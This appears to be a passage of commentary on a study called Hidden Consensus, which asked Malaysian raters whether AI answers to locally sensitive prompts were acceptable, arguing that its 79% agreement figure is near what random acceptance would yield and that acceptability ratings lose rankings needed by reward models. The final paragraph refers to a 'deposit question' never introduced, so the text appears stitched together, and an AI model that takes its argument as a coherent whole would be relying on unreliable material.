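*Hidden Consensus* asked people whether each answer was acceptable instead of which answer was best. Twenty Malaysian participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the answers. *Hidden Consensus* interprets this as agreement that choosing a single winner would hide, but the result doesn't show that people agreed about which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers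 at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 81% of prompts.

Asking whether each answer is acceptable also loses the ranking, so a reward model can't learn which of two acceptable answers is better. Narrow questions can also miss the point of the project. Psychiatrists may agree perfectly on whether an answer contains a disclaimer and still not know whether the answer would help someone who is suicidal. Zhang and colleagues propose the more drastic step of removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would make the scores fairer, but the benchmarks would no longer test how systems handle refusals and unclear requests.

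A team can treat parts of the same item differently. For the deposit question, it can add the tenant's country to the prompt and have a lawyer settle whether the 30-day deadline is right. It can then record how many people prefer each length, and train the system to give the short answer first and offer the longer one.
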